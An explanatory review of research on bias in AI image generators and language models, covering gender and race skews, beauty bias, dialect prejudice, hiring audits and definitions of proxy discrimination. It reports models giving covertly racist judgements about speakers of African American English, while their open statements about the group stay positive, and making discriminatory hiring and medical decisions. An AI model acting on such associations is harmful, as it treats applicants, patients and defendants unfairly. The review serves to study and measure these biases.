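Balestrio tested two newer commercial models in January 2026 with prompts that did not mention an occupation. Across 1,600 pictures from each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image showed women 94% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 showed men 71% of the time. Pooling the two sets would have given 62% women and hidden both skews. Gemini's result is hard to explain as a copy of the web, where pictures lean towards men. Later training or other design choices may have produced it, but the outputs alone can't show which.

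Small changes in a prompt's wording can change how often an image model shows men or women, so an audit that uses only one prompt can be misleading. GPT Image 1.5 produced men 99% of the time for "a human being" but women 73% of the time for "someone". *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) found that Midjourney showed men in 82% of pictures when the prompt named an occupation, but in 66% when it described the work instead.

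An audit that asks only for portraits can miss some of a model's bias. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) tested four recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana Pro, and found more biased content in comics and storyboards than in single photographs. A comic needs several characters with different roles, which gives a model more chances to follow a stereotype.

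### Race, skin tone and looks

Both models in Balestrio's test were more alike on race, since software classified about 96% of the people in their pictures as white. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, used prompts that hint at race without naming it. They asked three generators for people with certain occupations, surnames or home towns, then compared the results with US census data. Their measure is the total variation distance:

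TVD = ½ × Σ |share in pictures − share in census|

Suppose a town is 60% Black and 40% white, but a generator shows its residents as 20% Black and 80% white. The distance is ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4, so 40% of the pictures would have to change for the shares to match.

Flux Schnell and Google's Imagen 4 Fast both had an average distance of 0.31. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo did worst, at 0.45, but it also produced the widest range of skin tones. The average distance doesn't show which groups are missing. Imagen 4 Fast produced only 172 pictures of people classified as Black, out of about 15,000, and showed too few Black people for prompts such as "a person from Baltimore". The classifications are imperfect, because another AI model made them and its labels often differed from human reviewers' judgments about who looked Hispanic.

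Mucher and colleagues do not treat census figures as the correct benchmark. Choosing a benchmark is a value judgement that measurement cannot settle. About 5% of American lawyers are Black, and a generator that matched this figure would be accurate but would also repeat the results of past exclusion. A school might want pictures that show pupils what they could become, while a researcher illustrating a report on the legal profession might want the real proportions.

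Even if image generators showed groups in equal numbers, they could still portray them differently. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) audited 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026, using prompts that never mentioned looks. Twenty-three generators had enough rated pictures to compare with photographs of real people, and human raters judged the faces from all 23 to be more attractive. On the two main automated measures of attractiveness, every generator's white faces scored higher than its Black faces.

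The automated measures were trained on human ratings, so they might themselves be biased towards white faces. To check this, the researchers applied them to photographs of real people. The gap between white and Black faces was 0.23 standard deviations on one measure and 0.38 on the other, compared with 0.61 and 0.74 for generated faces. Bias in the measures therefore can't account for the whole gap in generated faces.

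Alvero and colleagues also ran a hiring experiment with 570 Americans. Some participants first assessed job applications that carried AI-generated faces. All participants then assessed a common set of candidates shown with photographs of real people. Those who had seen generated faces rated these candidates as less trustworthy and less suitable for the job, and recommended fewer of them for interviews. Retouched photographs had no such effect. The researchers had picked generated faces that people found especially attractive, so more typical ones might have a weaker effect.

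## Do today's language models still make biased associations?

GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, made racially biased associations in a word test, even though it showed almost no social bias on the standard tests of the time. When Bai and colleagues asked it ambiguous questions, such as which of two unemployed people had not worked hard enough, it correctly answered 98% of the time that it did not have enough information. But when they listed 16 words and told it to write "black" or "white" after each one, it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words, such as "joyful", and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, such as "agony". Researchers have since studied whether such answers predict unfair decisions, how much they result from the test itself, and whether newer models give them too.

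### Two tests for models that avoid open stereotypes

Researchers can measure associations in a word embedding directly, but companies keep the internal numbers of most commercial models secret. Bai and colleagues therefore relied on what the models write. Their word association test gives a model two words or names that stand for groups, such as "Julia" and "Ben", and a shuffled list of other words. The model has to assign every word on the list to one of the two. The score is

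bias = (share of the words given to A that fit the stereotype of A) + (share of the words given to B that fit the stereotype of B) − 1

A score of 1 means every choice followed the stereotype, 0 means no pattern, and −1 means every choice went against it. In one test, GPT-4 divided seven sciences and seven humanities between "boy" and "girl". It gave "boy" five sciences and two humanities, and "girl" two sciences and five humanities, so its score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

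Bai and colleagues tested 21 stereotypes on eight models that had been through alignment training: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, Alpaca-7B and three sizes of Llama 2 Chat. These are some of the average scores from the main run in 2024, which the Bai and colleagues supplement lists:

| Stereotype | Eight models | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Dark skin with unpleasant words, light skin with pleasant ones | 0.78 | 1.00 |
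| "Black" with unpleasant words, "white" with pleasant ones | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Disability with unpleasant words | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| "Black" with guilt | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| "Black" with weapons | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Men with careers, women with family | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Men with science, women with humanities | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| Black surnames with unpleasant words, white surnames with pleasant ones | −0.03 | 0.00 |

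Larger models tended to score higher. The smallest Llama model averaged 0.03 across all the stereotypes and the largest 0.25, while GPT-4 averaged 0.39 and Claude 3 Opus 0.41. According to the article, 19 of the 21 stereotypes appeared across the models, but the supplement's count for the main run is only 15.

The table also gives a reason to doubt the most striking result. English speakers use the colour words "black" and "dark" for moods and disasters as well as for people, and the association with unpleasant words disappeared when surnames stood for the groups. But the surnames were weak signals of race, so this doesn't prove that the colour words caused the association. One of the "Black" names was Johnson, which many white Americans share. The results for guilt are harder to explain through colour, and the gender tests don't use colour words at all.

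Bai and colleagues created a relative decision test to find out whether the associations affect decisions. The model first writes short profiles of two people from different groups and then divides two roles between them. In one version, a Black and a white preschooler enter a drawing competition, and the model suggests which child should draw "painful" and which "joyful". The score is the share of decisions that follow the stereotype, so 0.5 is neutral. On average, the models' decisions disadvantaged marginalised groups, though less consistently than their word choices did. The strongest racial effect was in hiring, where GPT-4 tended to recommend the white candidate for an executive job and the Black candidate for a secretarial one. Contrary to expectation, the models favoured gay candidates.

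GPT-4 made fewer biased decisions when it judged one person at a time than when it assigned roles to a pair. With a pair, it had to give someone the worse role, but it could answer yes for everyone when judging people separately. Some bias remained in the separate judgments, where GPT-4 answered yes 91% of the time when asked whether a woman should study science, compared with 100% for humanities.

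GPT-4's word choices also predicted its decisions. The odds of a discriminatory decision were 2.7 times as high at a score of 1 on the word test as at a score of 0, a difference that would raise a 50% chance to 73%. But the researchers measured this link by putting both tasks in a single prompt and matching their content. GPT-4's word choices were therefore already in the text when it made the decision, and part of the correlation may come from the model staying consistent with them.

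### Judgements based on dialect

A person's way of writing can suggest their race even if nobody mentions it. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave language models tweets in African American English (AAE) and the same content in standard American English. One pair began "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". The researchers then measured how likely the model was to continue a phrase such as "a person who says this tends to be" with each of a list of adjectives. For an adjective x, the association with AAE is the average of

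log [P(x | AAE text) / P(x | standard text)]

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 2% after the AAE version and 1% after the standard one, the result is log 2 = 0.69. The team tested 12 versions of five models (GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) on 2,019 matched pairs of tweets and on tweets that differed in content.

The adjectives came from a series of surveys that began in 1933, in which people picked traits to describe ethnic groups. A preprint of the study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), lists the five strongest for each source:

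| Source | Adjectives |
|---|---|
| People describing African Americans, 1933 | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
| People describing African Americans, 2012 | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT-4 describing African Americans | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |
| GPT-4 describing writers of AAE | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' stereotypes about AAE speakers are more negative than any that experiments have recorded in people. The comparison is uneven, because the survey participants described a named group while the models described the writers of particular tweets. People who read the same tweets might also have chosen harsher words. GPT-4's own responses are better evidence, since it described African Americans positively when the group was named but linked their dialect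 to bad traits. A general bias against non-standard writing could not fully explain this, because the researchers also tested Appalachian English and text with errors.

Dialect also affected the models' hypothetical decisions. They linked African American English (AAE) with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and standard English with psychologist, professor and economist. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in AAE and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they sentenced 27.7% of AAE writers and 22.8% of standard English writers to death. No court decides cases this way. The figures show that dialect can change a model's output, but they don't measure how much it would matter alongside real evidence.

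Alignment training improved only the models' open statements about African Americans. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the adjectives for African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For speakers of African American English (AAE), it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could easily be chance. The gap therefore widened because the open statements improved, with no clear sign that the hidden stereotype had grown. Hofmann and colleagues suggest this happened because developers filter out open racism and train against it, but include no examples that teach a model to treat AAE and standard American English equally.

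Later work fits this explanation. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Bui and colleagues in which models linked speakers of German dialects to traits such as being uneducated. The bias was stronger when the prompt named the dialect than when it only gave examples, the reverse of the pattern for race. Developers have probably put less effort into discouraging stereotypes about Bavarians than about Black Americans. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), the prompt's format also affected the bias, which was stronger when models compared matched tweets directly than when they rated each one separately.

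Dialect can also affect how a model responds to a user. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, to complete 2,219 sentences taken from Wikipedia. Some requests began with a statement such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". Others gave no biography but used African American English (AAE) or Singaporean English. Gemma failed to complete the sentence 630 times when users said they were Black, usually because it asked for more information or replied conversationally. It failed 116 times for requests in AAE and 95 times for requests in standard English with no biography.

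Haq and Saldías conclude that sounding like a member of a group gets better results than claiming to be one. Their control condition suggests a simpler explanation, that adding a biography caused the problem and African American English did about as well as ordinary English. Dialect also made the answers' tone more negative by less than two percentage points. The researchers wrote the dialect prompts themselves and used only one short instruction per dialect, so real speakers might get different results.

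### Does a forced choice reveal an association?

The word association test has no option for "neither". Suppose a model gives "black" a 51% probability and "white" 49% for every unpleasant word, and the reverse for every pleasant one. If it always writes the more probable word, it scores 1, the same as a model that gives those words a 99% probability. GPT-4's score of 1, the maximum, therefore shows the direction of its associations but not their strength. A model might also treat the task as a puzzle and sort the words into the categories it infers are intended.

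People seem to do exactly that. Oldenhof and colleagues gave a version of the test to 40 Dutch speakers, using words from Straattaal, a street variety of Dutch that borrows from the languages of migrant communities. Participants assigned each of six Straattaal words and their standard Dutch equivalents to one of two names, such as Mohamed and Thomas. Their average score was 0.84, and in 100 of the 160 completed tests every choice followed the stereotype. The researchers conclude that many participants noticed the two kinds of words and applied a rule to all of them. Because that is deliberate reasoning, they suggest that "indirect" may describe the test better than "implicit". Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025) had criticized such tests in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* for lacking a direct human comparison. This experiment provides one,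 and the models' high scores look less remarkable beside it.

A high score may also reflect knowledge of who uses a word. "Doekoe", the Straattaal word for money, comes from Sranan, a language of Suriname. A model that links it to people with a migration background has learned something about who uses it, but the link doesn't by itself show hostility toward them.

Oldenhof and colleagues also tested seven models on 75 pairs of words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.80, while Qwen3-30B, a smaller open model, scored 0.05. When the prompt named the language varieties and ethnic groups, the models' scores rose by 0.36 on average, while people's scores did not change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, both from late 2025, are the newest models in any of these studies, so there is still little direct evidence about models released in 2026.

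The models' word choices agreed fairly well with the ratings they gave when asked directly, with a correlation of 0.58, compared with only 0.19 between people's IAT scores and direct ratings. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest that both kinds of prompt draw on the same learned associations in a model. If so, GPT-4's split over race would arise because training discouraged one way of expressing an association but not others.

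Models may also reproduce the expected result because they were trained on articles about the tests, since Bai and colleagues took many of their words from published IATs. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) found a similar effect with economic biases. GPT-4o and Qwen followed reports of what other people had done, even when the reports clearly revealed nothing about those people's preferences. The researchers warn that papers about human bias can become self-fulfilling prophecies for language models. They did not test stereotypes about social groups, so this explanation is only a possibility for the word association test.

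A task with right and wrong answers can show whether a model is following instructions or a stereotype. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (Cohen and Kincaid, 2026) uses such a task, modeled more closely on the original IAT. The model is given a word such as "salary" and chooses between two pairings. In one block the options are "male + career" and "female + family", and in the other they are "male + family" and "female + career". For "salary", the correct answer is always the pairing that contains "career". If the model makes more mistakes when "career" is paired with "female" than with "male", the stereotype has interfered with the task.

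The researchers first checked that the models answered in the required format, which they did more than 98% of the time. They then compared accuracy between the two blocks. The table gives the drop in percentage points when the pairings went against the stereotype, with 95% intervals:

| Model | Gender and career | Gender and science |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.6 (2.6 to 17.3) | 2.0 (0.3 to 5.7) |
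| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.7 (0.2 to 4.9) | 0.2 (−0.2 to 1.1) |
| GPT-5 | 0.4 (−0.3 to 1.7) | 0.1 (−0.3 to 0.7) |

Claude's mistakes are hard to explain as obedience, because following the instructions would have produced the right answers. The effect is also small. Each block had 80 words, so a drop of 8.6 points is about seven extra mistakes. GPT-5's result is harder to interpret. People make few mistakes on the IAT, which is why psychologists time them. When a model sorts nearly every word correctly, counting its mistakes shows very little about the associations it has learned.

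### Reasoning before answering

Many newer models can write out intermediate steps before they give an answer. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, ran the word association test with and without this reasoning. They used 15 stereotypes that had produced consistent results for Bai and colleagues and repeated each test 50 times. The average scores were:

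| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning cut Claude's score by about 69% but made no significant difference for Gemini or Llama. The drop from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to o3 was just as large, but these are different models, so reasoning may not be the only cause. Claude's result is the clearest because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model.

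The effect also depended on the stereotype. Across all the models, reasoning reduced the association between Black people and guilt the most, followed by the one between men and careers. It had almost no effect on associations with skin tone or body weight. Apsel and Jones point out that "dark", "light", "fat" and "thin" often describe things other than people, so a model may not recognise that those tests are about social groups.

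A second experiment supports this interpretation. It used neutral words that usually appear near positive words, such as "restore", or near negative ones, such as "cause". The models associated "restore" with pleasant words and "cause" with unpleasant ones, and reasoning did not weaken the pattern. Reasoning therefore probably helps some models detect a sensitive subject and apply their alignment training, rather than suppressing learned associations in general. That could make decisions fairer, or only improve answers on tests that a model can recognise. Apsel and Jones also cite earlier studies in which reasoning made bias worse on direct questions.

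Reasoning could help explain why other results differ. Oldenhof and colleagues kept reasoning to a minimum when they tested GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both scored high. Cohen and Kincaid used default settings, under which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reason before answering and Claude Sonnet 4 does not. Of those three, only Claude showed clear interference. Neither study varied reasoning on its own, so this explanation is only a guess.

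### Why audits of hiring disagree

Human employers in the United States have consistently favoured white applicants in résumé experiments. Audits of language models have found bias in both directions.

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three models that turn whole documents into embeddings. They added names to real résumés and ranked each résumé by its cosine similarity to a job description. The models favored White-associated names in 85% of comparisons and Black-associated names in 9%. They favored men's names in 52% and women's names in 11%.

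Studies of chatbots published in 2025 mostly found an advantage for women, but their results on race differed. Jiafu An and colleagues, in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned names and qualifications. Women received higher scores than equally qualified men, and Black men received lower scores than equally qualified white men. The differences would change a candidate's chance of passing a typical cut-off by about one to three percentage points. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, David Rozado had 22 models choose between two résumés, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, then swapped the names. The models chose the woman 57% of the time. When they rated each résumé separately, the difference was negligible.

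In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that language models favored Black job applicants as well as women. With simple prompts, telling the models not to discriminate kept the gaps small. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. They reduced the gaps by editing the models' internal activity.

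The type of model is one likely reason for the disagreement. In an embedding model, a name affects the ranking through the words that usually appear near it, much as in WEAT. Chatbots go through alignment training, which may overcorrect and favour groups that have often faced discrimination. No one has isolated this cause, and the lower scores for Black men show that any overcorrection is uneven.

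Results also depend on the task. Rozado's models had to pick one person, which can turn a slight preference into a lost job, while separate ratings allow two candidates to tie. Bai and colleagues tested something different by having GPT-4 assign an executive job to one person and a secretarial job to another. A model could prefer Black applicants for interviews and still steer them towards lower-status work. To learn how a screening tool behaves, an employer would have to test it with the model, instructions and kind of decision the company uses.

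The same model can favour transgender patients for some medical services and cisgender patients for others. Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, asked seven models to give a single appointment to either a transgender or a cisgender patient. When asked directly, all seven responded that the two should be treated equally. But OpenAI's and Google's models gave transgender patients more of the appointments for HIV tests and mental health care, while most models gave cisgender patients more of those for gynaecology and breast care. An auditor who averaged the results across services could find no bias, even though a transgender man might wait longer for gynaecological care.

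When Hirsch and colleagues also added symptoms of equal urgency to both patients' files, the preferences weakened but did not disappear. Asking for an explanation reduced the gaps in gynaecology and prostate care but not in HIV testing or mental health. The explanations are not a reliable guide to what caused the preferences, since a model's stated reasons may differ from the actual ones.

### Biases that models develop themselves

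Some biases do not come from the training data. Wu and colleagues had language models assign tasks to members of invented groups that did not differ in ability. The models could not have learned stereotypes about these groups from web text, yet they came to give different groups different work. They assigned tasks less fairly than people did in the same experiment, and newer and larger models were less fair than older and smaller ones.

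The cause is that anyone who learns from experience has to choose between exploiting what has worked and exploring what might work better. Suppose an automated recruiter hires from two groups, and 80% of the people in each would succeed. It hires one person from each group, then always picks from the group with the better record. There is a 32% chance (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) that one of them succeeds and the other fails. The group whose member failed then has a recorded success rate of zero, and the recruiter never hires from that group again because the other group's rate always stays above zero. The recruiter's records will seem to justify this choice, since they contain no evidence against it.

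A test given before a model starts work would not detect a bias that forms later. Wu and colleagues tried changing the information the models received, the structure of the task and the instructions, but most of these changes had little effect. Rewarding the models for exploring reliably helped, and it gave members of every group a chance to show what they could do.

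## How can a model discriminate without being told race or sex?

The language models in the hiring audits reacted to names. An employer can delete names, race and sex before a model reads an application, but the model can still treat groups differently if other variables are correlated with race or sex.

### Two groups and two districts

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a firm for interviews. Half belong to group A and half to group B, and they live in two segregated districts:

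| District | Group A | Group B | Invited in the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 400 | 100 | 60% |
| South | 100 | 400 | 40% |

Past recruiters ignored people's group and simply preferred applicants who lived near the office, which is in North. Group A still did better, because most of its members live there:

Group A: (400 × 0.6 + 100 × 0.4) / 500 = 56%

Group B: (100 × 0.6 + 400 × 0.4) / 500 = 44%

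The firm deletes each applicant's group from these records and trains a model on them. The model predicts a 60% chance of an invitation for applicants from North and 40% for those from South. If the firm invites everyone whose predicted chance exceeds 50%, it invites every applicant from North and none from South, which is 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The firm still sends 500 invitations, but the gap between the groups has grown from 12 percentage points to 60.

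The cut-off causes this growth. A model that selected applicants at random, giving those from North a 60% chance and those from South a 40% chance, would keep the old rates of 56% and 44%. But it would match the recruiters' past decisions only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while the cut-off matches them 60% of the time. A designer who wants the most accurate model will therefore choose the cut-off.

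Deleting the district as well may achieve little. Suppose three other variables, such as an applicant's school, sports club and first employer, each predict the right group for 70% of people, and their errors are independent. A model that follows the majority of the three is right 78% of the time, almost as often as one that uses the district. In their 2016 article *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst call this problem redundant encoding.

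### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon ran into this problem with an experimental program that rated job applicants from one to five stars. Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported in October 2018 that a team had started the work in 2014 and trained its models on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the program was not rating applicants for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

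Engineers made the program neutral towards those terms, but they could not rule out that it would find other ways to sort candidates by sex. The program also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. Dastin's sources said recruiters had looked at the recommendations but had not relied on them alone, while Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The public evidence comes from people who knew the project, so nobody outside Amazon can tell how large the bias was.

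### What counts as proxy discrimination?

Most people would call "women's college" a proxy for sex, but researchers disagree about what makes using a proxy discriminatory. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) compares definitions based on statistical association, causal effects and intentions, and concludes that the term covers several related concerns.

A second version of the example helps to separate the definitions. In the commuting case above, recruiters considered distance and ignored group. In the second version, they were prejudiced and invited 60% of group A and 40% of group B, wherever people lived. The invitation rate is then 56% in North and 44% in South. A model trained on district alone will again invite everyone from North and nobody from South. It makes the same decisions in both cases, although only the second set of recruiters was prejudiced.

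Barocas and Selbst describe proxies as criteria that are "genuinely relevant" to a decision and also happen to reveal membership of a protected group. The commuting case fits this description if living nearby matters for the job, but the prejudice case does not, because the district indicates only an applicant's likely group. In their scheme, the fault in the prejudice case lies in the prejudiced labels.

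Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, reach the opposite result in both cases. They count a neutral rule that harms a protected group as proxy discrimination only if the rule is useful at least partly because it harms that group. This can happen because someone wants to exclude the group, or because the protected trait helps to predict the outcome. Their test is to add the trait to the model and see whether the suspected proxy still predicts anything. In the commuting case it does, since applicants from North have a 20-point advantage within each group. In the prejudice case, the district predicts nothing once the model includes group membership, so it was only a proxy for it.

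Prince and Schwarcz illustrate the distinction with a hypothetical life insurer. Its program charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns to give African Americans better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which raise the risk of certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to have the variants, so it is a proxy for genetic information. Although the customers who pay more are mostly Black, membership is probably not a proxy for race, because it would predict claims just as well in a model that included race.

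Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, look inside the model. They search its code for an intermediate calculation that is closely associated with the protected trait and also influences the output. For a calculation X and a trait Z, they measure the association as

association = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(Z|X) is the uncertainty about someone's group that remains once we know the district, and H(X, Z) is the total uncertainty about both. The association is 1 for a perfect proxy and 0 for an unrelated variable. In the example it is 1 − (0.72 + 0.72) / 1.72 = 0.16, which looks low for a variable that identifies the right group 80% of the time. Influence is how often the decision changes when the calculation's result for one person is replaced with the result for another person drawn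 at random, which in this example is half the time.

Both versions of the example have the same association and influence, so this method does not distinguish them. Whether either counts as proxy use depends on the thresholds the analyst sets. A person must then judge whether the use is acceptable, for example because the business needs it. But the method can find proxies that don't show up in the results. Datta and colleagues imagine a bank that uses postcodes to favour white applicants, then offers loans to people who have shown little interest and will probably decline. The offers are no longer associated with race, but one calculation in the code still sorts people by race.

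Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, base their definition on what would happen if someone changed the proxy. A model's output R is free of proxy discrimination through a variable P if, for any two values p and p′,

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

The "do" means setting the variable by intervention, not observing it. The model would invite every applicant if the firm recorded all their districts as North, and none if it recorded them all as South. The two sides are 1 and 0, so both cases fail the test.

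That result assumes that the district is a proxy, which the data cannot establish. Kilbertus and colleagues let the analyst label a variable as a proxy if the protected trait influences it, as it would if landlords turned group B away from North. The analyst can instead call it a "resolving variable", meaning that its influence on the decision is acceptable. Their example is graduate admission at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. Within departments, women did slightly better than men. These figures show no discrimination against women if choice of department is accepted as a fair reason for the gap, but someone who asks why women chose those departments may disagree.

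The four definitions give these verdicts:

| Definition | Commuting case | Prejudice case |
|---|---|---|
| Barocas and Selbst: a relevant criterion also reveals the group | Yes, if distance matters for the job | No, the labels are at fault |
| Datta and colleagues: a component is associated with the trait and influences the output | Yes, if 0.16 passes the threshold and the use is unacceptable | The same |
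| Kilbertus and colleagues: changing the proxy changes the output | Yes, if the district counts as a proxy | The same |
| Prince and Schwarcz: the variable is useful because it predicts the trait | No | Yes |

Prince and Schwarcz's definition best identifies cases where deleting a trait merely hides its use. The commuting case falls outside that definition but is still harmful, since 80% of group B do not get an interview. Prince and Schwarcz consider ordinary disparate impact a separate problem that also matters.

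### Why a firm may need the data it wants to delete

A firm that doesn't record applicants' groups cannot tell the two cases apart, because it sees only that recruiters invited more people from North. Prince and Schwarcz therefore suggest allowing or even requiring firms to collect data on protected traits, so that firms, regulators and litigants can test for proxies.

The same data can help to remove a proxy's effect. The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed a method for this in 2011. A firm includes the protected trait when it trains the model, so that other variables do not pick up the trait's effect. When the model makes predictions, the firm gives everyone the trait's average value. In the prejudice case, all applicants would then get a predicted chance of 50%, and the firm would need better information to choose between them. In the commuting case, the predictions would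 stay at 60% and 40%, and the model would still invite 80% of group A and 20% of group B.

Keeping a proxy can also work better than deleting it. Suppose a model awards 5 points for each year of experience, and living in the North district gives people two extra years on average because most employers are there. If the district is deleted from the model's inputs, residents of North still get an extra 10 points on average through their experience. Kilbertus and colleagues show how a model that is given the district can subtract those 10 points. The correction requires a correct account of what causes what, and it does not remove any influence of group membership that does not pass through the district.

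### When the model predicts the wrong thing

None of these corrections helps if the model predicts a poor measure of what matters, a problem called label bias. The best-known example comes from a 2019 study in *Science* by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, who examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The algorithm did not use race, and it tried to find the patients with the greatest needs by predicting how much each would cost to treat.

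The algorithm used costs as a stand-in for health needs. Sick people generally cost more because they need more treatment, but Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed a problem. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

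The researchers estimated the effect of the label in several ways:

| Measure | Using costs | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Black share of patients who qualify automatically, in a simulation that gives equally sick patients equal priority | 17.7% | 46.5% |
| Black share of the highest-risk 3%, when a new model predicts chronic illnesses | 14.1% | 26.7% |
| Extra chronic illnesses among Black patients with the same scores as white patients, in national data | 48,772 | 7,758 |

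The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, while the new model had to predict them, which helps explain why the first correction is larger. For the last row, the researchers worked with the algorithm's maker on data from 3.7 million patients. A score that combined predictions of health and cost removed 84% of the excess. Almost all of that improvement came from changing what the algorithm predicted.

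A count of chronic illnesses is also an imperfect label, because doctors can record only the illnesses they diagnose, so a group with less access to care may look healthier than it is. The researchers therefore also checked blood pressure and laboratory results, and these too showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same scores. Label bias is harder to detect in hiring, because an employer cannot similarly measure which rejected applicants would have done well.

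### The case for keeping informative proxies

Removing a proxy usually discards some useful information. When Evolv stopped using commuting distance, for example, it lost one of its best predictors of who would leave their jobs. Banning a variable can also hurt the group the ban is meant to help, because decision-makers may replace the variable with a cruder guess.

Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr sent about 15,000 fictitious job applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City for a field experiment published in 2018. They sent some before and some after "ban the box" laws stopped employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. At employers that had to remove the question, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the laws and 43% more afterwards. When employers could no longer see that a Black applicant had no criminal record,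 they seem to have assumed that he might have one.

Prince and Schwarcz accept that a program with direct information, such as whether someone finished college, has less need to rely on a trait that merely predicts it. They think proxy discrimination is most likely when no other data captures what the trait predicts, as with some genetic risks. In those cases, deleting the obvious proxies leads a program to use less obvious ones.

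Their reply to the argument from accuracy is that some laws forbid a type of discrimination because it would otherwise be profitable. An insurer could make accurate predictions from a genetic test or a report of domestic abuse, but people might then avoid the test or not report the abuse. An insurer that inferred the same information from a proxy would defeat the purpose of the law. The accuracy argument also depends on what the label measures. In the prejudice case, the model accurately predicts whom prejudiced recruiters would invite, and that accuracy is no reason to keep the district as an input.

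Agan and Starr's result is a good reason to test the effect of removing a variable, but it does not justify keeping every proxy. The employers in their experiment could still see names that suggested race. A program that wasn't shown names might have behaved differently, though it could also have inferred race from other information.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

In American law, disparate treatment means treating people worse because of a protected trait, and disparate impact means that a neutral rule burdens one group without justification. A firm that deliberately uses a proxy to exclude a group commits disparate treatment. In the mid-twentieth century, for example, banks and insurers refused to serve mostly Black areas, a practice known as redlining. Prince and Schwarcz note that insurance textbooks of the 1950s advised underwriters to find out applicants' race.

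A correlation alone does not prove disparate treatment. In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), a company had fired a worker shortly before he qualified for a pension. The Supreme Court held that years of service are distinct from age, even though the two are correlated. It added that the result would differ if an employer targeted people with a certain pension status because it assumed they were older.

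The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a case about a company that excluded many Black workers by requiring high-school diplomas for jobs that did not need them. In 1991, Congress wrote the rule into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on employment discrimination. Applicants must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". Even then, applicants can win if the employer refused to adopt an equally useful alternative that does less harm.

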